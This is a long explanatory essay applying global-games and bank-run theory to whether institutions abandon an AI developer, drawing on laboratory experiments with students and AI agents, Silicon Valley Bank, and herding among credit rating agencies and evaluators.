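Systems with strengths between 0 and 0.7 fall even though they would have survived if every institution had stayed. Their collapse is a run in the sense used earlier, because most institutions would have stayed if they had been credibly assured that the others were staying. Strength determines whether a run happens, mainly by shaping what institutions expect of one another. The theory therefore reconciles two rival accounts of banking panics, one that attributes runs to bad news and one that attributes them to fear alone.

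### When there is evidence that everyone can see

Institutions also have some evidence in common, such as a published rating, a court ruling or a developer's accounts. This public signal gives an estimate *z* of the system's strength, with a precision of α. Each institution weights the public signal and its private evidence in proportion to their precision, so its best estimate of the strength is (β*x* + α*z*) ÷ (α + β), with a precision of α + β.

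The condition for collapse is the same as before, and the indifferent institution still puts the chance of collapse at *c*. Combining the two conditions gives the equation that Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, derive, here slightly rearranged:

(α/√β)(θ* − *z*) − Φ⁻¹(θ*) = √(1 + α/β) × Φ⁻¹(*c*)

Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so it turns a share back into a point on the bell curve. If α is zero, the equation reduces to θ* = 1 − *c*. The table gives the equation's solutions for *c* = 0.3 and β = 16.

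| Precision of public evidence (α) | Strength it indicates (*z*) | Threshold (θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| No public evidence | – | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.05, 0.40 or 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.50 | Above 0.99 |

Vague public evidence has little effect on the threshold. When α is 1, the threshold is 0.68 after very good news and 0.77 after very bad news. When α is 4, it is 0.56 after very good news and 0.94 after very bad news, so a system of strength 0.8 survives after the good news but falls after the bad news.

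Public evidence moves the threshold this far because it changes what institutions expect of one another. After bad public news, an institution that is still undecided must have unusually good private evidence, so it expects most of the others to be more pessimistic. With α = 4 and *z* = 0, the undecided institution expects 78% of the others to leave on average. With *z* = 1 it expects 40%, and without public evidence it would expect 50%.

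Institutions therefore give public evidence more weight than its accuracy alone would justify. When α is 4, private evidence is four times as precise as public evidence. An institution that took the threshold as fixed would need private evidence only 0.25 better to make up for a fall in *z* from 1 to 0. When the threshold moves too, the institution needs private evidence 0.72 better, nearly three times as much. Morris and Shin call this effect the publicity multiplier. They cite Michael Chwe's study of television advertising as indirect support. Advertisers pay more per viewer for very large audiences such as the Super Bowl's, and Chwe found that the companies paying this premium sell products that people prefer to buy when others do too.

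When α is 16, the public evidence is as accurate as each institution's private evidence. If the public evidence indicates a strength of 0.65, the equation has three solutions. In one equilibrium only systems weaker than 0.05 fall, and in another nearly every system does. The middle solution, 0.40, is unstable, because a small shift in expectations would move institutions towards one of the others. A system of strength 0.6 could therefore survive or collapse, and the model does not determine which.

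The model has a single solution for every public reading *z* only if α/√β is at most √(2π), or about 2.51. With β = 16, the public precision α can be at most about 10. Above that limit, some readings still give a single solution. At α = 16, there are three solutions only when *z* lies between about 0.59 and 0.78, but a fall in *z* from 0.80 to 0.50 takes the threshold from almost 0 to almost 1. If private evidence becomes more accurate while α stays at 16, a single solution is certain again once β reaches about 41.

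### Why a shared test result works like a public announcement

An AI evaluator may send its report to a hundred institutions. They all depend on the same tests, so any error in those tests affects all of them. The evidence still looks private, because each institution reads the report and draws its own conclusions without any public announcement.

Suppose the report's estimate of the system's strength is typically off by 0.25, and each institution adds its own error, typically 0.05, when interpreting the report. The correlation between two institutions' total errors is then 0.96. If the hundred institutions had each run separate tests, their errors would largely cancel out, and the share leaving would follow the system's true strength. An error in the shared report instead makes all the institutions too pessimistic or too optimistic at once.

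An institution that sees a failing score in the report also knows that everyone else who uses the same evaluator has seen it, so it no longer has reason to treat every share of withdrawals as equally likely. Myatt and Wallace (2019), in *Information acquisition and use by networked players*, describe a similar pattern in a more general model, where clearer sources of information produce signals that are more correlated "and so more public".

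Small differences in interpretation keep the report from being perfectly public. By the logic of global games, these differences might be enough to single out one of the three outcomes in the table. The result would then be predictable in principle, but it would probably still change abruptly at some critical score.

A bad safety test result can make a run more likely in two ways. First, it can reduce the system's strength, because the developer must pay for repairs and may face claims. This effect is indirect, since a safe system may still be unable to survive many departures, while a rich owner can keep an unsafe one running. Second, the result can lower *c*, because an institution that keeps using a system after a failed test has more blame to fear if things go wrong. If that extra blame lowered *c* from 0.3 to 0.2, the threshold without public evidence would rise from 0.7 to 0.8.

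### A bank run in which the urge to leave peaks early

In an actual bank run, leaving becomes more attractive as others leave only until more depositors want their money than Diamond's bank can pay. After that, each further withdrawal lowers the chance of being paid, which makes joining the queue less worthwhile.

Goldstein and Pauzner's *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* proves that there is only one equilibrium in this case, which the usual proof does not cover. They kept Diamond and Dybvig's bank but made the success of its investment uncertain, and gave each depositor a slightly noisy signal of the investment's prospects. Their proof requires strategic complementarity only over the range where waiting is still the better choice. In the equilibrium, depositors run if their signals fall below a single threshold, which rises with the early payment the bank promises.

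Diamond's numbers show how much that promise matters. Suppose a patient depositor considers every total share of withdrawals from 25% to 100% equally likely. Running then pays 1.24 on average, and waiting pays 0.89. If we ignore risk aversion for simplicity, the depositor runs, even though the bank's asset is certain to double in value if the bank keeps it. The asset would have to pay about 2.77 instead of 2 to make waiting equally attractive.

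Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that a bank should usually still promise more than 1, because insurance against sudden need is valuable, but less than it would if runs were impossible. Most runs in their model are still panics.

With an AI system, full complementarity may fail at the other end of the range. In the earlier example of a developer with 100 customers, the first departures could make staying more attractive. Goldstein and Pauzner's condition then fails, because staying gets better over part of the range in which it is already the better choice. A weaker result from Morris and Shin still applies. If there is a single tipping point, with staying better below it and leaving better above it, and the errors follow a bell curve, then there is exactly one equilibrium in which all institutions use the same cutoff. Morris and Shin do not rule out other equilibria with more complicated patterns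 of behaviour.

Goldstein and Pauzner also rely on errors spread evenly over a fixed range. Morris and Shin show that, in the broader family of games with two actions and identical players, the shape of the error distribution stops affecting the outcome once the errors are small enough. But they also report examples with three players, or with four possible actions, in which the shape decides the outcome.

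### A handful of institutions instead of thousands

The model assumes so many institutions that no single one affects the outcome. A frontier AI developer may have thousands of customers, but it deals with far fewer regulators, large insurers and respected evaluators. In Morris and Shin's simplest example, a decision about whether to invest, the cutoff is the same for two players as for an unlimited number, so having few players does not by itself invalidate the theory.

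When there are few institutions, the outcome depends partly on luck. Imagine ten equal institutions that all use the cutoff of 0.83 from the earlier example. A system of strength 0.75 collapses only if at least eight of them leave, and each leaves with a probability of 63%. About one time in five, at least eight will have bad enough evidence to leave. A system of strength 0.65 escapes collapse about as often. With so few institutions, 0.70 is better understood as the middle of a range where the outcome is uncertain than as a sharp threshold.

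Institutions that differ greatly in size are a bigger problem for the model. Morris and Shin describe a currency crisis with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on how well informed the large trader is compared with the rest. A large regulator or customer could matter in the same way.

A large player can also be on the system's side. Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, add a defender who can secretly pay to absorb part of an attack on a currency. The defender acts only when the currency seems moderately strong, because defending a very weak currency is hopeless and defending a very strong one is unnecessary. Traders who expect a strong defence attack less, which changes when a defence is worth paying for. Lukyanov and Yosifov prove, with computer-checked arithmetic, that one such game with no public signal has exactly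 three equilibria of the usual cutoff type.

For an AI developer, the defender could be a cloud company or an investor willing to cover the developer's losses quietly. If institutions can only guess whether such help will come, more than one outcome may again be possible. But this result requires rather special conditions. In the worked example, traders attack only if they are at least 92% sure of success, and all three thresholds lie below 0.09. The defender's costs must also fall within a limited range. The result shows that secret support can undermine the model's prediction, but gives little indication of how often it would.

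An institution may care about only some of the others. A hospital, for example, may depend on its software supplier and its national regulator but have no interest in what foreign banks do. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) studies players who need to coordinate only with their neighbours in a network. Coordination succeeds on a two-dimensional grid, where neighbours' information differs by many signals, but fails on a line, where players take only the safe action. For institutions that rely on AI, the safe action is arguably to leave, because they know what they would lose by leaving. If so, chains of institutions that each watch only the next one could be more fragile than the basic model suggests.

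### Precisions that nobody has measured

Whether the model gives one outcome or several depends on α and β, and nobody knows either for AI. Research on coups shows what data we would need to estimate them. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fitted the same game to data from about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. To estimate how precise the plotters' information had been, they needed to know how many people had joined each coup, as well as whether it took place and succeeded.

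Direct counts of participants rarely exist, so Baker and colleagues used descriptions of the coups. They treated conspiracies as small attempts and coups with popular support as large ones. All 198 small attempts failed, while 71 of the 82 large ones succeeded. From such patterns they estimated the ratio corresponding to α/√β at 1.02 in their simplest version and about 1.75 after accounting for each country's circumstances. Both are below the limit of 2.51.

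These estimates are encouraging for the theory, but they don't test whether there is only one equilibrium, which Baker and colleagues had to assume to fit the model. Their measure of size is also crude. A similar study of AI would need dozens of episodes, including failed withdrawals, with a count of the institutions that withdrew in each.

Without such data, the model cannot predict whether a particular developer will fall if 70% of its institutions leave. It is more useful for predicting the direction of changes. Easier exit should raise the threshold, and more accurate shared evidence should make the threshold more sensitive to news. But the effect of public evidence can differ when players start from different beliefs instead of a common one. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) finds that a sufficiently precise public signal can then ensure a single threshold equilibrium.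 Regulators and software companies may well start from different beliefs about AI, so more public testing would not necessarily make the outcome less certain.

### When institutions learn from one another's withdrawals

So far the evidence has come from outside the game, but institutions also learn from what others do. They can use a falling share price or a visible departure to judge both how strong the system is and how others are likely to act.

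Angeletos and Werning study this by letting players trade a financial asset before they decide whether to attack. The price combines everyone's private evidence into one public signal. Better private evidence then makes the price more accurate too, so improving the private evidence no longer guarantees a single outcome. For example, if the public signal is always as precise as the private evidence, the ratio α/√β equals √β and passes the limit of 2.51 once β is above about 6.3. In their main model, several equilibria always exist when the private errors are small enough.

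Angeletos and Werning get similar results without a market, when players see a noisy public signal of how many others are attacking. In *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021), the signals can even be private. Each player sees, with some error, how far the attack exceeds or falls short of the strength of its target, and several equilibria appear once the typical error is below about 0.40. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015) shows that the simple threshold equilibrium can also disappear when players tell one another what they know, as regulators do when they share inspection findings.

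This is the most serious objection, because it applies to the case that matters most here, where institutions watch each other. How much it weakens the model depends on how much they can see. If most exits are customers quietly switching to a rival, the private-evidence model remains a fair approximation. But when bans, downgrades or a developer's share price give accurate public signals, a system of middling strength may have no fixed threshold, and its survival can depend on which outcome institutions expect. Time is a further complication, because a system that survives one wave of withdrawals has shown that it is not among the weakest.

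## What experiments with people and AI agents show

In a laboratory, researchers can set the strength of a system, decide who learns what about it, and repeat the game many times. Real events can't be repeated this way, so nobody can find out what would have happened in the US government's break with Anthropic if customers had been better informed. Researchers have run such experiments with students for decades, and more recently with AI agents.

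### Students use cutoffs, but not always the predicted ones

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) is the best-known test of the threshold model. A longer early version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students. The students repeatedly chose between a safe action that paid a fixed 20 or 50 points and a risky action that represented joining an attack on a currency. The risky action paid Y points if enough students chose it and nothing otherwise. A higher Y meant a larger payoff and a weaker currency, so fewer students were needed for an attack to succeed. In most sessions, a successful attack needed 10 of the 15 students when Y was 40, but only 5 when Y was 60.

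In 13 sessions everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each student saw only a private signal that could be off by up to 10 points. About 92% of the students' strategies fitted a cutoff, meaning the student chose the safe action below some value and attacked above it. The table gives the average cutoffs in sessions with the rule just described.

| Safe payoff | Best cutoff for the group | Private signals: theory | Private signals: students | Public information: theory | Public information: students |
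|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 42 | 44 | 38 |
| 50 | 50 | 66 | 57 | 64 | 53 |

In three of the four cases, the students attacked more readily than the theory predicts, which brought them closer to the cutoff that would have earned the group the most. Institutions that rely on an AI system do best as a group if they all keep using it. If they also lean toward what is best for the group, they will abandon systems somewhat less readily than the theory predicts.

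Public information made little difference. It lowered the value of Y at which attacks began to succeed by about 2.5 points on a scale of 80, which made a successful attack about 3 percentage points more likely. The range in which some attacks succeeded and others failed was, if anything, narrower with public information (2.6 points against 3.7), although in theory public information allows several outcomes and similar groups could have behaved very differently. Heinemann and colleagues concluded that behaviour can be predictable even when theory allows several equilibria.

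This weakens the worry that widely shared evidence would leave an AI system without a fixed threshold. But the students stayed in the same group for 80 situations under each payoff, and saw the results after every ten. Institutions deciding whether to abandon a major AI system would have no such practice. In the students' first round, only about 11 of the 15 followed a cutoff.

Szkup and Trevino found a larger departure from the theory in a later experiment, reported in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*. They paired students in New York for 50 rounds. The risky action cost 18 points and, over most of the range, paid off only if both partners took it. About 93% of the students used cutoffs, but the accuracy of their signals had the opposite of the predicted effect.

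| Typical error of the signal | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |

A lower cutoff means students took the risk more often. Accurate signals made them bolder, although in theory they should have become more cautious. Szkup and Trevino then asked other groups of students what they expected. On average, these students estimated the true state about correctly, but they were too optimistic about their partner when signals were accurate and too pessimistic when signals were vague.

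For an institution that relies on an AI system, staying is the risky action. Poor information about the system could therefore drive institutions away by making them doubt one another, even if it contained no bad news. The size of the effect would probably differ in a large group, since two people coordinate more easily.

People may also react less to public news than the model predicts. In *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (2025), Szkup and Trevino report that people rely too heavily on private information when the outcome depends on what others do, but not when they decide alone. This bias would weaken the publicity multiplier.

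### Thirty artificial investors in a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper of 2026, replaced the people with software. Their game simplifies the mutual-fund model of Chen, Goldstein and Jiang. A fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can redeem early. Redeeming pays 1, but the fund must sell 1.25 of its assets to raise that money. If *W* investors redeem and the fund's investments have strength θ, each investor who stays receives:

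2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) ÷ (50 − *W*)

Below a strength of 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do, and above about 0.77, staying is better. Between those values, the better choice depends on how many others redeem. At a strength of 0.6, for example, an investor should stay unless at least 20 others redeem.

Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The Q-learning agents learned by trial and error, starting with no knowledge of the rules. Each agent kept a running estimate of the payoffs from redeeming and staying at each level of strength. It usually chose the action with the higher estimate, sometimes experimented, and then moved the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Each group of 30 agents trained for 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times.

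The other agents were 30 separate copies of one language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528. Each copy read the rules in a prompt and decided once. The researchers repeated this three times.

| Treatment | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the strength | All switch from redeeming to staying at about 0.56 | All redeem below 0.5 and stay above 0.77, but split in between |
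| Everyone knows the strength, and the fund may default | Many redeem at strengths of up to about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Private signals, off by up to 0.01 | Close to the predicted threshold | Close to the predicted threshold |
| Private signals, off by up to 0.05 | Redeem more than predicted | Close to the predicted threshold |

In the treatment with default, the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return is still 2θ, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before. The language-model agents did so, but the Q-learning agents redeemed far too often, even when staying invested was better regardless of what the others did.

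A run of bad luck can cause this. Suppose the strength is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying pays 1.6 on average. Each default cuts an agent's estimate of that payoff by a tenth, and five in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94. The agent then favors redeeming, which pays a certain 1, and rarely tries staying again, so its estimate tends to stay too low. Five defaults in a row are unlikely in any given five rounds but very likely at some point over many thousands of rounds. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided even cold ones. Slower learning only delayed the problem, while smaller losses in a default reduced it considerably.

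The language-model agents disagreed when several outcomes were possible. At a strength of 0.55, some copies stayed because they expected the others to see that everyone gains by staying. Others redeemed because they assumed that investors would play safe, treated both actions as equally likely, or prepared for the worst. All the copies had received the same prompt, with the model's randomness setting at zero, but tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to produce different arguments. Institutions that consult the same model may therefore get different advice.

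Private signals removed most of this disagreement about how to reason. At the same strength of 0.55, with signals off by up to 0.05, all 30 copies assumed the others would follow a cutoff, and 16 redeemed because their own signals were low. The paper's formula gives an average of about 22, so it fit that run only approximately, but it fit closely across the full range of strengths.

The prompt may explain a good deal of this agreement, because it described the signals much as a textbook on global games would. Some copies recognised the theory in their written reasoning. Anand and colleagues argue that the model was not simply repeating known solutions, because its copies disagreed when they all knew the strength. That argument is weaker for the treatment with private signals, where the copies agreed on the textbook solution. The researchers expect more disagreement if a prompt does not explain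 how the signals work, and a company's purchasing software will rarely have such an explanation. Wording also mattered, since fewer agents redeemed when the prompt did not mention funds or investors.

### Seven language models and a bank

Results from one language model may not hold for others. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models, each playing all 15 depositors of a bank over 12 rounds. The depositors could see the bank's condition one round late but could not communicate. The bank failed in 27 of 35 trials, although it would have survived if the depositors had left their money in. It failed in all five trials with each of two GPT models, Claude Sonnet and GLM, but survived all five with a DeepSeek model. The same DeepSeek model failed every time in a related game in which lenders decide in turn whether to renew a loan. The choice of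 model and the order of decisions can therefore matter as much as the fact that the decision-makers are language models.

The high failure rate partly reflects the design. Fu and colleagues deliberately set the bank near its tipping point. Each agent also reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to draw its action at random. An agent that reports a 5% chance in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds.

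Early commitments made failure much less common. When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before leaving, the bank survived 26 of 35 trials, compared with 8 when they couldn't. Paying depositors to stay helped less, saving the bank in 19 trials, partly because the promised payments added to its debts.

Language models are also imperfect substitutes for people in experiments. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, gave gpt-4.1-mini the choices from an earlier laboratory experiment. Like the human participants, it moved towards the safer bank and withdrew more as the risky bank became more vulnerable. But its choices varied less than theirs, so simulated crowds may be more uniform than real ones.

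### Why AI decision-makers might make crises more abrupt

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a global game to model what happens when AI systems replace some human investors. They expect AI to bring more precise signals, more shared data and faster action, each with a different effect.

More precise private information doesn't change the threshold for withdrawing, but it makes the switch from staying to withdrawing more sudden. Shared data can do more harm, because AI systems that learn from similar sources have more evidence in common, and precise common evidence can make several outcomes possible again.

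Speed raises the threshold itself. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that a human who tries to run gets out in time with probability *p*, while an AI system always does. If AI systems make up a fraction μ of investors, the threshold is:

θ* = *k* × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

Here *k* is the cost of staying divided by the payoff from staying if there is no crisis. When *k* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6, a financial system with only human investors fails if its strength is below 0.30. This threshold rises to 0.40 if half the investors use AI and to 0.50 if all of them do, because more attempted exits succeed.

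The fund experiment supports the prediction about sharper signals, since both kinds of agent switched more abruptly when their errors were smaller. Szkup and Trevino's experiment complicates the prediction, because better signals also moved the students' cutoff.

The evidence on shared data supports the model less well. Copies of one language model with identical information split instead of all moving in the same direction, and public information did not make the Frankfurt and Barcelona groups less predictable. The Q-learning agents did move together, and when there was a risk of default, they moved towards exiting. Much seems to depend on whether software learns from its own losses or reasons from a description of the problem.

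None of these experiments tests the effect of speed, because no player could act faster than another. Real bank runs provide some evidence on that.

### How fast Silicon Valley Bank lost its deposits

On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw $42 billion of its $165 billion in deposits, and the bank expected more than $100 billion of further withdrawals the next day (Kelly and Rose, *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023*, 2025). Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. The table compares this run with others, using figures from the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023).

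| Bank | Year | Share of deposits insured | Share withdrawn | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual | 2008 | 74% | 10% | 16 days |
| First Republic | 2023 | 32% | 57% | 7 to 14 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 day |

The run on Silicon Valley Bank was roughly eight times as fast as the one on Continental Illinois, which lost about 3% of its deposits a day. The economist Darrell Duffie points out that more money left Silicon Valley Bank in one day than the total assumed for a month in a US liquidity rule.

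Smartphones and social media, the usual explanation, probably account for only a small part of the difference. Large companies have been able to move money electronically since the late 1970s, and one official described the run on Continental Illinois as lightning fast. The St. Louis Fed estimates that newer technology saves smaller depositors a few hours, or a day or two at most. It gives more weight to the links between Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, many of whom shared venture capital backers that advised them to leave. Kelly and Rose also stress that the bank depended on venture capital and technology companies, which had been under pressure for a year. Washington Mutual's customers were more varied, and far more of their money was insured.

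A company that already uses several AI models can often switch between them by changing a setting, so it could leave a developer very quickly. The run on Silicon Valley Bank suggests that this speed matters most when customers are closely connected. An AI developer's customers might be connected by sharing investors or consultants, or by using the same software to choose a model.

### When software chooses the AI supplier

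Some companies may let software choose an AI supplier for each task. Software that keeps a running score of each supplier's performance resembles the Q-learning agents. A few outages or failed tasks could push a good supplier's score below that of a mediocre but steady rival. The software would then stop sending the good supplier work and would get no new results showing that the problem had passed. Continuing to send that supplier a small share of tasks could prevent this.

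An outage also hits many customers at once, so similar software could make them all leave on the same day. This would be a shared reaction to bad news rather than a run, because no customer's software would need to predict what the others would do.

A language model that advises on suppliers is more like the DeepSeek agents. It may discount a short run of bad luck, but its advice could vary with the wording of the question, and copies of it could make conflicting predictions about what other customers will do.

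The numbers from these experiments do not apply to institutions deciding whether to keep trusting an AI system. Students in the 2001 study earned about €14 to €22 for a session, whereas an official who keeps a dangerous system in use can lose their career. The students also had a table showing how many of them had to attack for the attack to succeed at each value of Y, though some knew Y only roughly. Institutions have no comparable table for an AI developer.

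The main limitation is that the researchers wrote rules under which each departure harmed those who remained. The experiments can show how people and software behave under those conditions, but not whether, or how much, departures hurt an AI system's users. A customer who leaves too early can also come back, perhaps within a day, if the system is still running.

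## How evaluators copy one another, and what happens when rules depend on their ratings

Evaluators read one another's reports, so when five of them pass an AI system, some may have copied the others. An institution that counts their verdicts as five separate pieces of evidence may have less evidence than it thinks. Most of what we know about such copying comes from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to default.

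### Copying because others may know more

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses information cascades to explain why people conform and why mass behaviour is fragile. In a cascade, people follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each evaluator's test is right 70% of the time. The evaluators publish pass or fail verdicts in turn. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them, and follows its own test if the evidence is evenly balanced.

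The first evaluator reports what its test showed. The second does the same, because a result that conflicted with the first would only leave the evidence evenly split. If both pass the system, the third knows of two passing tests. It then passes the system even if its own test is a fail, because the passes outnumber the fails two to one. The fourth evaluator therefore learns nothing new from the third's verdict, and it and every later evaluator are in the same position as the third.

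If the system is unsafe, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two evaluators both pass it and a 49% chance that both fail it. Otherwise they disagree, and the third evaluator is in the same position as the first. The chance that a cascade settles on the wrong verdict is 9 ÷ (9 + 49), or about 15.5%. It rises to 24.7% if evaluators toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, because some then discard a result that later evaluators could have used.

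An evaluator working alone would be wrong 30% of the time. A cascade is wrong about 15.5% of the time, and the error stays there however many evaluators join, because most of their test results go unused. If 21 evaluators published their test results and everyone went with the majority, they would be wrong only 2.6% of the time.

A hundred matching verdicts can thus rest on two tests, and very little new evidence can overturn them. Suppose a hundred evaluators have wrongly passed an unsafe system, and someone publishes one failed test of the same quality. Known passes now outnumber known fails by only one, so the next evaluator's own test matters again. The chance that later evaluators settle on failing the system is then about 59%.

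Real evaluators usually publish scores and methods along with a verdict, so others can learn more from them and a pure cascade is less likely. The example best fits short public labels such as "approved" or "high risk".

### Copying to avoid being wrong alone

An evaluator in a cascade believes the verdict it gives, but other evaluators may copy a verdict they think is wrong because they expect less blame if everyone makes the same mistake. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein proposed this explanation of herding in 1990.

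Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that a system is unsafe, but every rival evaluator has passed it. The evaluator would lose 10 points of reputation if it were wrong alone, and 3 if it were wrong with the others. Failing the system has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, while passing it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The evaluator therefore passes a system it believes is probably unsafe, and would have to be at least 77% sure that the system was unsafe before failing it.

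Concern for reputation can delay the first withdrawal of a passing rating, because the first evaluator to fail a system disagrees with all the others. It can also speed up later withdrawals, because once a few rivals have failed the system, an evaluator that still passes it risks being the only one. More evidence would help in an information cascade, but it may do little here, since the evaluator already knows enough to disagree.

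### How closely credit rating agencies follow one another

Lugo, Croce and Faff (2015), in *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies*, studied 9,242 US securities backed by risky home loans. All of them received a downgrade, or a warning of one, between June 2007 and July 2011. For each agency, the study estimated how much a rival's downgrade raised the rate at which the agency downgraded the same security, after adjusting for loan quality and other features.

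| Agency | After a downgrade by Moody's | After a downgrade by S&P | After a downgrade by Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | – | +141% | +21% |
| S&P | +145% | – | +68% |
| Fitch | +59% | +65% | – |

Fitch downgraded before S&P in 64% of the securities they both rated, and before Moody's in 55%, yet its downgrades had the least influence on the other agencies. Lugo and colleagues attribute this to Fitch's weaker reputation and smaller market share. If AI evaluators behave similarly, an early warning from a little-known group may have little effect until a better-known one repeats it.

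Some of this apparent copying could be a shared reaction to bad news about the loans, and adjustments can't fully rule that out. In *Herding Behavior between Rating Agencies*, Rieber and Schechinger (2019) separated the two by using changes in which analyst covers a company. Agencies rotate their analysts between companies, and some analysts are habitually more pessimistic than others. A downgrade that happens because a pessimist took over contains no news about the company, so rivals that follow it are copying.

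A study of ratings of US and European companies from 1995 to 2016 found that a one-notch change caused by an analyst's temperament moved other agencies' ratings by an average of 0.4 notches, about half as much as the ratings normally move together. Rating agencies therefore copy one another substantially, but treating all agreement as copying would overstate the effect by a factor of about two.

An agency that downgrades first can also lose business, because most governments pay for their own ratings. *First-mover disadvantage* (Klusak, Kraemer and Vu, 2022) examined ratings of 102 countries from 2000 to 2019, a period when S&P usually led the downgrades. Each one-notch downgrade by S&P raised the probability that the country would cancel its contract within three years by 2.4%. Turkey, for example, ended its contract in January 2013 after a series of downgrades. The average effect is small,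 but it gives every agency some reason to let another downgrade first.

AI evaluators may face a similar loss even if no developer pays them. They need the developer to give them access to test a model before its release, and they may fear losing that access after a harsh report.

### Ratings that keep investors together

Ratings can also influence investors without giving them new information about a company. *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits, 2006) argues that a rating can determine which of several possible outcomes investors expect. An earlier version by Boot and Milbourn (2002) models how this happens, and invented numbers can illustrate the model.

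Suppose each company borrows 100. Four in five can choose between a safe project that pays 220 and a risky one that pays 280 half the time and nothing otherwise. The rest have only the risky project, and lenders cannot tell which companies these are. If lenders expect every company with a choice to take the safe project, they must charge a repayment of 111 to break even. If they expect every company to take the risky one, they must charge 200.

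A company that owes 111 keeps 109 from the safe project but only 84 on average from the risky one, so it chooses the safe project. A company that owes 200 keeps 20 from the safe project and 40 on average from the risky one, so it chooses the risky project. In both cases the lenders' expectation comes true. The company switches from the safe project to the risky one once it owes more than 160.

Suppose that some lenders, such as pension funds, are allowed to lend only to companies with a "safe" rating, and trust that rating enough to ask for 111. If they supply more than 45% of the money, the company owes less than 160 even if everyone else demands 200, so it plays safe. The other lenders can work this out, so they ask for 111 too.

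The rating works here because rules require enough investors to follow it. Such rules have existed in the United States since at least 1936, when regulators barred various financial institutions from holding low-rated bonds. The agency can also try to prevent trouble by putting a company "on watch" and asking for changes before downgrading it. Moody's gave the telecoms companies KPN and France Telecom 12 to 18 months to bring their debt into line with their new ratings.

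*Credit Ratings and Investments* (Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, 2023) reports an experiment that supports this account. Ratings strongly influenced investors, mainly by changing what they believed about other investors rather than about the company. Public evidence moves the threshold in a global game for the same reason.

A trusted rating of AI systems could steady institutions in the same way, but the protection ends if the good rating is lost. In Boot and Milbourn's model, a "risky" rating forces out the lenders bound by the rule, and the remaining lenders can no longer use a rule to predict the outcome.

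### How a downgrade can cause the default it predicts

Many loan contracts contain rating triggers, which raise the interest rate or require early repayment if the borrower's rating falls. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of companies reported having such triggers. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) shows that these contracts can make a downgrade self-fulfilling even when the rating agency cares only about accuracy.

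In his model, a company's cash flow rises and falls at random. The owners default, meaning they stop paying the lenders, when cash flow falls too low for them to gain by continuing. The agency sets the cash flow level below which it will downgrade the company.

Suppose the agency becomes slightly stricter and downgrades the company at a higher cash flow than before. The company then pays more interest at that cash flow, which leaves less for its owners, so they have less reason to keep it going and default earlier. Default is now more likely at any given cash flow, which makes the agency's ratings too generous. To stay accurate, the agency must become stricter again, which raises the company's interest costs further. The process ends when neither side has reason to change its decision again, or when the company defaults immediately.

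A simpler case with invented numbers shows why accuracy does not prevent this. A company's cash flow next year is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150. It owes 60 in interest if its rating is good and 90 if its rating is bad, and it defaults if it cannot pay. The agency gives a good rating when the chance of default is below 20%. That chance is 10% with a good rating and 40% with a bad one, so either rating would be accurate.

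If the range of cash flow slips to between 39 and 139, the chance of default with a good rating becomes 21%, so the agency has to downgrade. The downgrade raises interest to 90 and the chance of default to 51%. Weaker cash flow accounts for 11 points of the 41-point increase, and the downgrade itself for 30. Analysts call this sudden drop a credit cliff.

Rating agencies have struggled with this circularity. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, S&P explained that it usually ignored triggers, because "to lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Moody's instead began to test whether companies could survive if all their triggers went off. Manso objects that a company can fail this test and still deserve a good rating. In the example, the company with cash flow between 50 and 150 would fail because its chance of default at the higher interest rate is 40%. If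 the agency keeps the good rating in place, that chance is only 10%.

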